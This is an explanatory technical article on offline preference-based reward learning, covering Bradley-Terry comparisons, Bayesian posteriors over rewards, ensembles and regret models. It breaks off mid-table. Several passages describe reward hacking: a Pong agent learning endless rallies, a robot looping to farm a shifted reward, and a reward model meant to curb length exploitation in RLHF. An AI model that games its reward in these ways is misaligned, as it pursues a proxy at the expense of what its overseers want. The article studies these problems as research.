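# Learning a distribution over reward functions from human comparisons and training a policy on recorded data

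## The problem, the data and the steps

Offline preference-based reward learning trains a robot or other automated agent from recordings of past behaviour and a person's answers about which of two recorded clips they prefer. A learning program uses the answers to estimate what the person wants, then uses the recordings to work out how to achieve it without trial and error in the world. A handful of answers will fit many different accounts of what the person wants, so several of these methods keep a distribution over those accounts instead of picking one. Whether the distribution makes the resulting behaviour more robust depends on how the learner uses it.

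*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) presents a method, Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), that trains a policy from recorded data and human comparisons. Suppose a person wants a small simulated robot to patrol an open maze in counter-clockwise orbits, but the recordings contain only trips between random start and goal points. None of them includes a complete orbit, so copying them would give the wrong behaviour. But a short stretch of almost any trip goes round part of the maze in the right or wrong direction, and a person can see at a glance which of two stretches is better. OPRL learns from these judgements and joins pieces of different trips into a behaviour that no single recording contains.

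### States, rewards and returns

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in a state s, which for the maze robot is its position and velocity. The agent takes an action a, here a push along two axes, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting point produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

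A reward function r(s, a) assigns each state and action a number for how desirable the pair is (in some papers it depends on the state alone). The return R of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return. The environment or a programmer usually supplies r, but here the learner has to infer it.

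### Two datasets

The first dataset holds the recordings, split into transitions. Each transition consists of a state, the action that followed and the next state, with no reward. Shin and colleagues allow the recordings to come from a random controller, a mixture of policies or people doing other tasks. The second dataset holds the comparisons, each consisting of a pair of segments and a person's choice between them. It is much smaller than the first. In one small maze from D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded datasets for testing offline reinforcement learning, Shin and colleagues had a million transitions and trained on 15 comparisons.

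In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) formally separate the recordings from the comparisons, because the recordings are evidence about how the world responds to actions and the comparisons are evidence about what the person values. More comparisons cannot make up for recordings that miss the relevant part of the world. Pace and colleagues therefore measure success against the best policy that the recordings would support if the learner had the true reward function.

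Comparisons take people little time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long. They could also call the clips equally good, which the learner treated as an even split between them, or impossible to compare, in which case it dropped the pair. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

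### From answers to rewards

To learn from a choice, the learner needs an assumption about how the person's reward function produces it. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. For segments A and B:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

The rationality coefficient β sets how closely the person's choices follow the returns. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the segment with the higher return when β is large. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

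| Return gap R(A) − R(B) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

Fitting a reward function means adjusting it until the model gives the person's actual answers a high probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. At β = 1 and a gap of 3, the penalty is 0.05 for an answer in the expected direction and 3.05 for an answer in the other direction, so one careless click can strongly affect the fit. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human error does not fall to zero as the gap widens. Under that assumption, the probability of the expected answer at a gap of 3 is 91% instead of 95%, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

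The formula uses only the difference between two returns. If a constant c is added to the reward at every step, the returns of two k-step segments both rise by kc, which cancels, so c can't be inferred from any number of equal-length comparisons. This is often harmless, because if every episode lasts equally long, every policy gains the same amount. If episodes can end early, it matters a good deal, since a positive constant gives the agent a reason to keep the episode going and a negative one gives it a reason to finish. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, mainly because an ending gives away information about the goal, and shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero.

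Comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward either. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so the data can't distinguish strong preferences with careless answers from weak preferences with careful ones. The usual practice is to fix β, often at 1, and learn the scale as part of the reward function. Scale doesn't affect which policy is best for a single reward function, but it matters when a learner averages several, because the one with the largest numbers would dominate. Christiano and colleagues normalised each of their reward models before averaging them.

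*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what unlimited comparisons could reveal when β is known. If people compare segments of every length, including a single step against an empty segment, their choice probabilities determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparing segments of unequal length fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every reward. Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy answers carry more information than perfect ones. A person who never errs picks the better segment every time whether the gap is 1 or 3, so the answers reveal the order of the returns but not their sizes. Order alone is not enough when actions have random results, because the agent then has to weigh a gamble against a sure thing. Noise has this advantage only if it has exactly the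 Bradley-Terry form, which real people are unlikely to match. Most of OPRL's own benchmark tests had no such noise, because a program answered in place of a person and always chose the segment with the higher true return.

### Why many reward functions fit

In practice the data are limited. Fifteen two-way answers can form at most 32,768 patterns, while a reward network of the size Shin and colleagues used has about 177,000 adjustable weights when its input is the maze robot's four-number state. Many settings of those weights will reproduce all fifteen answers.

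Suppose the person prefers a clip of the robot moving down the left-hand side of the maze to a clip of it moving up the same side. A reward for counter-clockwise motion, for moving downwards anywhere, or for being near the bottom-left corner would explain the choice. The first two disagree on the right-hand side, where counter-clockwise motion runs upwards, so one comparison of clips from there would distinguish them. Without that comparison, a learner that commits to a single reward may commit to the wrong one.

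Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. One example is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a trajectory the added terms cancel except at the two ends, and the best policy does not change. Two very different reward functions can therefore lead to identical actions. For robustness, the important uncertainty is about which policy is best, and a wide spread of reward functions is an imperfect sign of it.

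### Missing data, noisy answers and different people

Uncertainty about one person's reward function is epistemic when it comes from a lack of data, so more comparisons can reduce it. For example, suppose a person compares the same two segments, A and B, 10 times and prefers A in 7 of them. With β = 1, a 95% confidence interval for A's return minus B's runs from about −0.4 to 2.1, so B could still have the higher return. If the person prefers A in 700 of 1,000 answers, the interval shrinks to between 0.7 and 1.0.

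More answers reduce the uncertainty about the gap in reward between A and B, but they don't reduce the noise in the answers themselves. After a thousand answers, the learner's estimate of the gap is accurate, yet the person will still choose B about 30% of the time. A learner that treated this noise as uncertainty about the gap would keep asking about the pair and learn almost nothing.

Disagreement between people can look the same as noise in one person's answers. Suppose 73 answers in 100 favour A. One person with a gap of 1 and β = 1 would produce that split, but so would a hundred perfectly consistent people of whom 73 like A and 27 like B. If half of a group wants clockwise orbits and half wants counter-clockwise ones, the pooled answers imply a gap of zero, and extra data only make the learner more confident in a reward function that describes nobody. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023),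 in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for influences on the answers that the learner does not observe, including both disagreement and irrationality. Their model gives each state a distribution of values instead of a single value. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that such a distribution discards the link between one person's answers. The people who like A may be the same people who dislike C, and a separate distribution for each state cannot represent that. Recording who gave each answer is the obvious way to preserve this link. OPRL assumes one person with one reward function, and a distribution built on that assumption covers only missing data and answer noise.

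### The steps, and what "offline" means

The whole job runs roughly as follows.

1. Cut the recordings into segments and form candidate pairs.
2. Fit a distribution over reward functions to the answers so far.
3. Pick the pair whose answer would be most informative, put it to the person, refit, and repeat until the budget of questions runs out.
4. Use the learned reward function to label every recorded transition.
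5. Train a policy on the labelled recordings with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.
6. Decide how cautious the policy should be where plausible reward functions disagree. This choice often alters step 4 or 5.
7. Check the learned reward function, its uncertainty and the policy.

OPRL's algorithm covers the first five steps. It uses the distribution to choose questions, then labels each transition with a single number, which discards the distribution's spread before policy training starts. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same sequence and labels transitions with the average of several reward models, but it accounts for uncertainty during training by shortening the agent's horizon (using a smaller γ) wherever the agent's estimates of future return disagree most.

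In the offline setting, the agent cannot make new rollouts, meaning fresh attempts in the real environment, or rely on an accurate simulator. Pace and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where a program cannot try out drug doses on patients to see what happens, but clinicians can still say which of two treatment histories went better. The learner may therefore ask further questions about old recordings, and OPRL depends on them. In a stricter version, the learner has a fixed set of comparisons and cannot ask for more. Pace and colleagues instead train a model of the environment on the recordings, generate imagined trajectories from it and ask people to compare those. This keeps the agent out of the real environment, but people have to judge events that the model may have predicted incorrectly.

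Early evidence against gathering all the comparisons in advance comes from Christiano and colleagues, who got poor results when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, one of their agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns. However, their agents could act freely and so reach situations that no comparison had covered. An offline algorithm keeps the policy close to the recorded data, which should limit this problem, but it helps little if the comparisons cover only a small part of that data.

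### Origins

The idea of a distribution over reward functions comes from work on demonstrations. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) observed that an expert's behaviour usually has several reasonable explanations. In its example, an expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random back to itself or to one of two others, and a high reward in any of the three would explain this. Ramachandran and Amir started with a prior distribution over reward functions and used Bayes' theorem to update it on the expert's actions. They drew samples from the result, the reward posterior, by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). They also proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss under the posterior is the best policy for the average reward function. A learner that is judged only on expected performance therefore doesn't need the spread around that average once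 it has finished asking questions.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended learning from comparisons to deep neural networks, using comparisons of short clips and agents that kept acting throughout training. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) combined learning from comparisons with Bayesian reward inference by computing a posterior over reward functions from comparisons. This takes far less computation than using demonstrations, because testing a candidate reward function requires only adding up its rewards along each trajectory, not solving for the best behaviour under it.

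The fully offline version first appeared at a 2021 workshop. *OPAL* (Shin and Brown, 2021) tested both fixed and actively chosen comparisons and included the orbit task, but left a proper user study for later. The 2023 paper renamed the method OPRL and added a pilot study with six people. Shin and colleagues' contribution was to combine components they do not present as new, so that an agent can learn tasks nobody had in mind when making the recordings.

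## Fitting a Bayesian posterior over reward functions

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each candidate reward function a probability before the person has answered any questions. The likelihood is the probability that a candidate assigns to the person's actual answers, here through the Bradley-Terry formula. Multiplying the two for every candidate, then rescaling the products so that they sum to one, gives the reward posterior:

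P(r | answers) ∝ P(answers | r) × P(r)

Methods usually assume that a person's answers are independent once the reward function is fixed. The likelihood of fifteen answers is then the product of their individual probabilities, and the posterior after one answer can serve as the prior for the next.

### Three candidates and one answer

Suppose the maze robot's reward depends on two features, progress round the maze and time near a wall. Candidate A rewards only progress, B rewards only time near a wall, and C rewards progress and penalises time near a wall equally. Each candidate starts with a probability of one third, and β = 1. The person prefers a segment with one unit more progress and one unit less time near a wall than the other, a feature difference of (1, −1). Multiplying each of a candidate's weights by the matching difference and adding the results gives its return gap.

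| Candidate | Weights | Return gap | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| C | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The answer is strong evidence against B but barely separates A from C. A better second question would compare segments that differ by (1, 1). If the person prefers the segment with more of both features, that answer has probability 0.73 under A and B and 0.50 under C. The posterior moves to about 0.46 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.38 for C, making A the most probable.

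A learner that needs a single reward function can take the most probable candidate, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, or average the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After the first answer, the MAP estimate is C, while the average has weights of about (0.86, −0.33). Both reward progress and penalise walls, but C's wall penalty is as large as its progress reward, while the average's is only about 40% as large.

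C leads partly because its weight vector is longer than the other two. Shrinking it to length one lowers C's posterior probability after the first answer from 0.47 to 0.45. A more serious limitation is that the posterior assigns probability only to the listed candidates. If the person mainly cares about motor noise, which none of the three includes, more answers will only move probability among three wrong rewards.

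### Why inference from demonstrations was slow

Real weights vary continuously, so a learner can't list every candidate. The method in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) is typical. It starts with a uniform prior over the weights, updates it after each comparison, and samples from the posterior by MCMC, a random walk through the space of weights. At each step, the program proposes a small change and divides the posterior probability of the new weights by that of the old ones. It always accepts more probable weights, and accepts less probable ones with a probability equal to that ratio. Over a long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

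Every proposal therefore needs a likelihood. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that learns from demonstrations, assumes that an expert in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))

where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. Q\* depends on the reward function, so each proposed reward requires the program to solve the whole decision problem again. For an Atari video game, Brown and colleagues put the cost of one sample at more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

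The comparison likelihood contains no Q\*, so the program needs no simulator and no planning, which suits the offline setting well.

A learner that uses only comparisons lacks the information in an expert's choice of one action over all the others. Brown and colleagues measured the effect on 100 random grids of 36 squares, where solving the decision problem takes little compute. With two ranked random trajectories, which give one comparison, the learned policy's return was 1.78 below that of the best possible policy. With two optimal demonstrations, the gap was only 0.04. With 20 trajectories each, the gap was 0.006 for comparisons and 0.009 for demonstrations. But when all the demonstrations were optimal and they generated comparisons by ranking these above random behaviour, the gap was 0.034 for comparisons and 0.009 for demonstrations. Learning from comparisons works best with recordings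 of varied quality, which offline datasets often contain.

### Bayesian REX

Brown and colleagues tested their algorithm, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), on five Atari games. For each game, they ranked 12 recordings of partly trained agents by the true game score, which gives 66 pairs.

1. **Pre-train the features.** A neural network compresses four successive screen images into 64 numbers, φ(s). It learns to predict which of two recorded snippets ranks higher, which action came between two moments, what features come next and how many steps separate two moments. It also learns to reconstruct the images.
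2. **Freeze the network.** From here on the features don't change.
3. **Make the reward linear in the features.** The reward is r(s) = w · φ(s), with one weight in w for each of the 64 features.
4. **Add up the features of each recording.** Because the reward is linear, the return of a recording is w multiplied by its feature total. The sampler needs only 12 lists of 64 numbers and never has to look at the images again.
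5. **Sample w by MCMC.** Each proposal adds a little random noise to the current weights and rescales them to length one. The experiments used β = 1 and 200,000 steps. The program discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth after that, because neighbouring samples are nearly identical.

An earlier workshop paper by Brown and Niekum (2019), *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, already confined the random walk to the last layer. Each step then takes less computation, and the walk converges sooner because it has far fewer dimensions to explore. In the full version, generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor.

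Fixing the length of w sets the scale of the reward, but the largest possible return gap between two recordings still depends on the size of the network's features. With β fixed at 1, a network with larger features can therefore produce a narrower posterior from the same answers. The prior rules out any weights that give the lowest-ranked recording a negative return. Brown and colleagues chose this prior to make the learned rewards easier for a reinforcement learning algorithm to optimise, not to express a belief about the games.

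They then trained one agent on the average reward and another on the MAP reward. The table compares the two agents' game scores, averaged over 30 plays, with the scores of the best recording and of T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward function to the same rankings.

| Game | Best recording | Average reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
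| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both agents beat the best recording in every game, although the MAP agent only just did so in Seaquest. This is good evidence that 66 comparisons can yield a useful reward, but weaker evidence for keeping a posterior. T-REX has no posterior, yet it scored highest in Enduro and Seaquest. It also trains its features and scales its rewards differently from Bayesian REX, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of Bayesian inference. The two middle columns are easier to interpret because they use the same features and samples. Averaging helped a great deal in Enduro and clearly in Seaquest, but in the other three games the difference was smaller than the variation between plays. The experiment tests reward inference only with rankings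 that contain no human error, and it does not test offline policy training because the agents practised in the game for 50 million frames.

Features made a bigger difference than the choice between the average and the MAP reward. When Brown and colleagues pre-trained the network without the ranking task, scores fell from over 5,500 to under 200 in Beam Rider and to zero in Enduro. Training on the ranking task alone gave scores between 3,800 and 4,300 in Beam Rider, but in Space Invaders it gave about 1,400 to 1,480, better than the full set of tasks. The sampler produces a posterior in all of these cases, but the posterior's spread doesn't account for the possibility that another set of features would have been better. Brown and colleagues also used the samples to compute lower bounds on a policy's performance, and they warned that those bounds depend on good features. They left detecting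 a missing feature to future work.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process places a prior directly on reward functions, so the reward need not be linear in fixed features. The prior uses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the rewards of two inputs should be correlated. A comparison changes the estimated reward a lot for inputs similar to the ones compared and very little for dissimilar ones, and uncertainty stays high for inputs far from any the person has judged.

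*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) applies this idea to comparisons and obtains an expected reward and a variance for any trajectory. Because the logistic likelihood is not Gaussian, the exact posterior is not a Gaussian process, and the method approximates it. N comparisons involve up to 2N trajectories, so standard methods must factorise a matrix with up to 2N rows and columns. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore multiplies the computation by about eight. The computation is manageable with fifteen comparisons but not with hundreds of thousands.

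The kernel reintroduces uncertainty about features, because it determines which clips count as similar. If two clips are similar by the chosen measure but differ in something the person cares about, the process will predict similar rewards for them with high confidence. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the extreme case where the kernel's length scale is zero. The prior then treats the reward of each state as independent of the others, and the method reduces to Bayesian logistic regression. This avoids false assumptions about similarity, but a judgment about one state then gives no direct information about the reward of any other.

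### Laplace approximations

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. The program first finds the MAP weights, where the posterior peaks, by ordinary training. It then computes the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the negative log posterior at those weights, which measures how sharply the posterior falls away from the peak in each direction. The inverse of the Hessian is the covariance of the Gaussian, so the variance is larger in directions where the posterior is flatter.

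For a reward that is linear in its features, each comparison adds β² p(1 − p) x xᵀ to the Hessian, where x is the difference between the two feature totals and p is the fitted probability of the person's answer. If the two feature weights in the maze example each have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the single answer with x = (1, −1) gives MAP weights of about (0.34, −0.34). The variance along (1, −1) falls from 1 to about 0.69, but the variance along (1, 1) stays at 1 because the comparison gives no information about that direction. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so answers with a fitted probability near one half narrow the posterior more than answers with a fitted probability near 1.

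On a last layer with 64 weights, this approximation adds almost no computation to the original training and is reasonably accurate. *Personalized and situation-aware multimodal route recommendations* (2016), which infers travellers' tastes from comparisons of routes, explains that the posterior has a single peak and light tails in the linear case, and warns that the approximation can misrepresent a posterior with several peaks. Even with one peak, the true posterior is lopsided when there are only a few answers, because a very large return gap explains an answer about as well as a fairly large one. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it can't reproduce this shape.

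*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the Laplace approximation to give an ordinary trained network a posterior without changing its design or training an ensemble. Applying the approximation to only the last layer leaves out uncertainty about the features, as Bayesian REX does. *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (2024) describes applying it to the other layers of a Bradley-Terry neural network as well. The posterior then includes small adjustments to the features around the trained solution, but not the very different features that another training run might have found. Covering all the layers also takes much more computation and memory. For the maze reward network with its 177,000 weights, a full covariance matrix would have about 31 billion entries, so in practice the program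 has to simplify the matrix.

### Variational methods and the non-negative reward model

Variational inference approximates the posterior by adjusting the parameters of a simple distribution until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The training objective favours distributions that fit the human comparisons well and stay close to the prior. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust these parameters while the network trains, so the method scales to large models. However, the chosen family of distributions limits the shape of the approximation, and a family that treats the network's weights as independent usually makes the approximation too narrow.

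*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to score a language model's responses. A pre-trained language model reads a prompt and a response, then outputs the parameters of a distribution over a list of non-negative activations. A second distribution covers a list of non-negative weights that all responses share. The reward is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and the rewards of two responses go into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual. The priors favour lists in which most entries are close to zero, so that a factor such as response length contributes little unless the comparisons support it. Duan and colleagues intend the spread of the activations to capture ambiguity in human judgements, and the spread of the shared weights to capture epistemic uncertainty.

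They trained it on 40,000 comparisons, using a small model, Gemma 2B. It predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, against 68.8% for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 83.6%, though another method that also uses one model reached 83.9%. With a newer base model, the gains over the standard reward model were about three points on both tests. The correlation between reward and response length fell from 0.488 to 0.123 on examples written to make longer answers tempting. Fine-tuning a chatbot on a larger version of the reward model raised its accuracy in following instructions from 72.8% to 78.2% but lowered its accuracy on a commonsense test from 77.2% to 74.7%.

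These improvements are useful, but they mostly concern the reward's central values. The design changes the form of the reward as well as adding a posterior, and high accuracy doesn't show that the spread is wide where the reward is wrong. The language model that supplies the activations is also a single fitted network with no distribution over its weights. If it hasn't learned a distinction that people care about, the posterior over the shared weights can't represent that omission.

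### When people don't choose by summed reward

All of these posteriors rely on the assumption that people compare segments by adding up the rewards inside them. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) calls the correct account of how people choose "essentially an empirical question". Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) challenge the assumption most directly in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, where they propose that people judge a segment by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The regret of one step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the negative of the action's optimal advantage, where V\*(s) is the expected return from state s under an optimal policy. A segment's regret is the total over its steps, and the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

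Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a goal. One two-step segment moves towards the goal and another moves away from it. Both have a return of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that a person picks each segment half the time. But the first segment has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. With β = 1, a person who judges by regret picks the first segment 98% of the time.

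Suppose a Bayesian learner that assumes summed reward has two candidate reward functions. The true reward is −1 for every step, while the false reward is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. If the person favours the first segment in ten such comparisons, each answer has a probability of 0.50 under the true reward and 0.98 under the false one. With equal priors, the learner then assigns 99.9% probability to the false reward. More such answers make this worse, and exact sampling wouldn't help because the error is in the likelihood.

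Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 answers from 50 people, who had first learned the rewards of a delivery game played on a grid. The average penalty, the negative log probability described earlier, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These correspond to probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer the person gave, so the regret model fits better, though neither model predicts people well. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often when the training set had between 18 and 90 answers. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour. However, the researchers had collected part of the data to help the summed-reward model, and without that part, the rewards it learned led to worse than random behaviour.

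A learner can therefore have the wrong model of choice and still produce good behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, the 2023 follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, explains that if people judge by regret, a learner that assumes they judge by summed reward recovers the optimal advantage function instead of the reward function. The false reward in the robot example is that function. A robot that maximises it still walks straight to the goal, because every good step scores 0 and every bad one scores less. The paper proves that this holds whenever the best action in every state has a value of 0.

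Comparisons of equal length can't guarantee that value, since adding a constant to every step leaves the answers just as probable. If 2 is added to each step in the example, a step towards the goal earns 2 and a step away earns 0. The robot then earns 2 points each time it steps away and back, so it does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues checked this effect in 1,080 training runs on small grids with simulated answers. Treating the learned function as a reward, rather than taking the action it scored highest, changed performance in only 75 of them. In 73 of the 75, the direction of the change matched their prediction, which was based on whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop and whether the task required it to stop. Including segments that run past the end of an episode, with zero reward after the end, brought the best values closer to 0 but did not fix them at 0.

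Putting regret into the likelihood is an obvious remedy, but it requires computing Q\* again, which is what made Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning slow. In their 2022 experiments, Knox and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating feature totals for a fixed set of policies in advance and using the best of these policies for each proposed reward. The quality of the result depends on that set, and the method fits one reward function, not a posterior. Contrastive preference learning avoids computing Q\* by using the regret model to train a policy directly, without a reward function. *SP3O* (2026) gives an account between the two, in which people need to understand how the policy they are judging will play out but not what the best policy would do. In language model training, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses negative regret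 as its score.

Researchers can also change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that training people to compare segments by summed reward, or by regret, made their answers fit the chosen model significantly better. When people trained on one game and then judged another, only the training on summed reward carried over, possibly because the longer regret calculation had tired them. A better fit did not always produce a better reward, since the rewards learned from people trained on summed reward performed comparatively poorly.

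Comparisons are also harder to interpret when outcomes depend on chance, because a person may judge either a decision or its result. Suppose the choice is between a sure 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the win were only 9. Someone who ranks results without error puts the win first, the sure 0 second and the loss third in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from their answers which action is better. Someone who judges decisions by regret would prefer the gamble with the win of 11 even when it loses, which would show that it is the better action.

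People may also weigh risks in ways that neither account allows for. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulates choosers who follow cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people distort probabilities and feel losses more keenly than gains. When a learner assumed that these choosers maximised expected value, its error stayed higher as the number of comparisons grew, probably because it distorted the reward to explain their caution. A learner that estimated risk attitudes together with the reward kept improving. But when the simulated choosers did maximise expected value, the simpler learner did better, because the other needed data to estimate its extra parameters. Any posterior that treats the model of choice as unknown involves the same trade-off. It guards against false confidence from assuming the wrong model, but the same answers now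 have to determine both what people want and how they choose, and comparisons can't always separate the two, as with β and the scale of the reward.

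## Approximating the posterior with ensembles and dropout

Most neural reward models are too large for exact Bayesian inference, and a posterior over the last layer alone ignores uncertainty about the features. Another option is to train the same reward network several times from different random starting weights and use the disagreement within this ensemble as a measure of uncertainty. This needs only ordinary training code, but the copies are not guaranteed to disagree as much as samples from the true posterior would.

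### Training the members

To build an ensemble of K members, the program does the following.

1. Create K networks with the same architecture and give each its own random weights.
2. Optionally, give each network its own resampled set of comparisons. From N comparisons, the program draws N times with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. Statisticians call this the bootstrap.
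3. Train each network separately to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the penalty from the Bradley-Terry model averaged over the comparisons.
4. When new answers arrive, add them to the data and train every network again.

Many researchers leave out the bootstrap. With 15 comparisons, a resampled set contains only about 10 different ones on average, which is a large loss when each answer takes a person's time. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, gave every member the same data because training on less data worsens predictions. The members differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Shin and colleagues also found that different random starts were enough to produce diverse reward functions.

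The estimated reward is the average of the members' reward functions r_k, and the variance between members measures their disagreement:

r̄(s, a) = (1/K) Σ_k r_k(s, a)

Var(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k [r_k(s, a) − r̄(s, a)]²

For a whole segment, the program should add up the rewards within each member before comparing the totals across members. Suppose the members' rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of 50 steps. If each member's error is the same at every step, the returns have a standard deviation of 5. Adding the variances as if the errors were independent would give a standard deviation of only 0.7.

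The program can also average the members' predicted probabilities. If one member predicts a return gap of 1 and another predicts 3, their probabilities are 73% and 95% when β = 1, and the average is 84%. Using the average gap of 2 would give 88%, so averaging the probabilities partly accounts for the disagreement.

### When an ensemble resembles a posterior

The two-weight maze reward from the previous section shows how much an ensemble's variance depends on the details of training. The single answer in that example gives information about the weights along the direction (1, −1) but none along (1, 1). If each member's loss includes a penalty that pulls its weights towards zero, equivalent to the Gaussian prior used there, the loss has only one minimum because the reward is linear. Every member reaches that minimum, at about (0.34, −0.34), wherever it started. The ensemble's variance is then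 zero, although the posterior still has a variance of about 0.69 along (1, −1) and 1 along (1, 1).

The penalty can instead pull each member towards its own starting weights, drawn at random from the prior. Then, along (1, 1), where there are no data, the members keep their original variance of 1, which matches the posterior exactly. Along (1, −1) their variance falls to about 0.5, which is too low because every member learns from the same answer without allowing for its noise. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, also adding fresh noise to each member's training data makes the members exact posterior samples. With comparisons and neural networks the match is only approximate, and bootstrapping is a rough substitute for the added noise.

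*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language model rewards, keeps its ensemble diverse with the penalty that pulls each member towards its starting weights. Deep networks also have a source of diversity that the linear example lacks, because their loss has many low points and members with different starts can settle on quite different explanations of the same answers. But an ensemble gives each member a weight of 1/K, so explanations that training finds more often get more weight, regardless of their posterior probability.

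Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, give a simple example in which ensemble members disagree more where data is missing, as they should. They trained an ensemble on recorded rewards from a choice between two options, but the recordings contained only one of the options. The members disagreed about ten times as much on the option with no data, because their predictions there depended on their random initializations. The ensemble learned from rewards, but the same principle applies to learning from comparisons.

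That diversity can fade over repeated rounds of training. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) warns that members can converge to similar predictions. Its method tests each member on the newest comparisons before retraining and resets those that do badly.

### A common offset and scale

Comparisons of equal-length segments don't determine the reward's additive constant, so each ensemble member can learn a different one. Suppose Member 1 gives states A, B and C rewards of 1, 2 and 3, while Member 2 gives them 11, 12 and 13. Both members predict the same answer to every equal-length comparison among these states, but their rewards for each state have a standard deviation of 7.1, which looks like severe uncertainty.

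No comparison has covered a fourth state, D. Member 1 gives it a reward of 4, its highest, and Member 2 gives it 10, its lowest. The table shows the result before and after subtracting 10 from all of Member 2's rewards, which aligns the two members on A, B and C.

| State | Member 1 | Member 2 | Minimum | Standard deviation | Aligned Member 2 | Aligned minimum | Aligned standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
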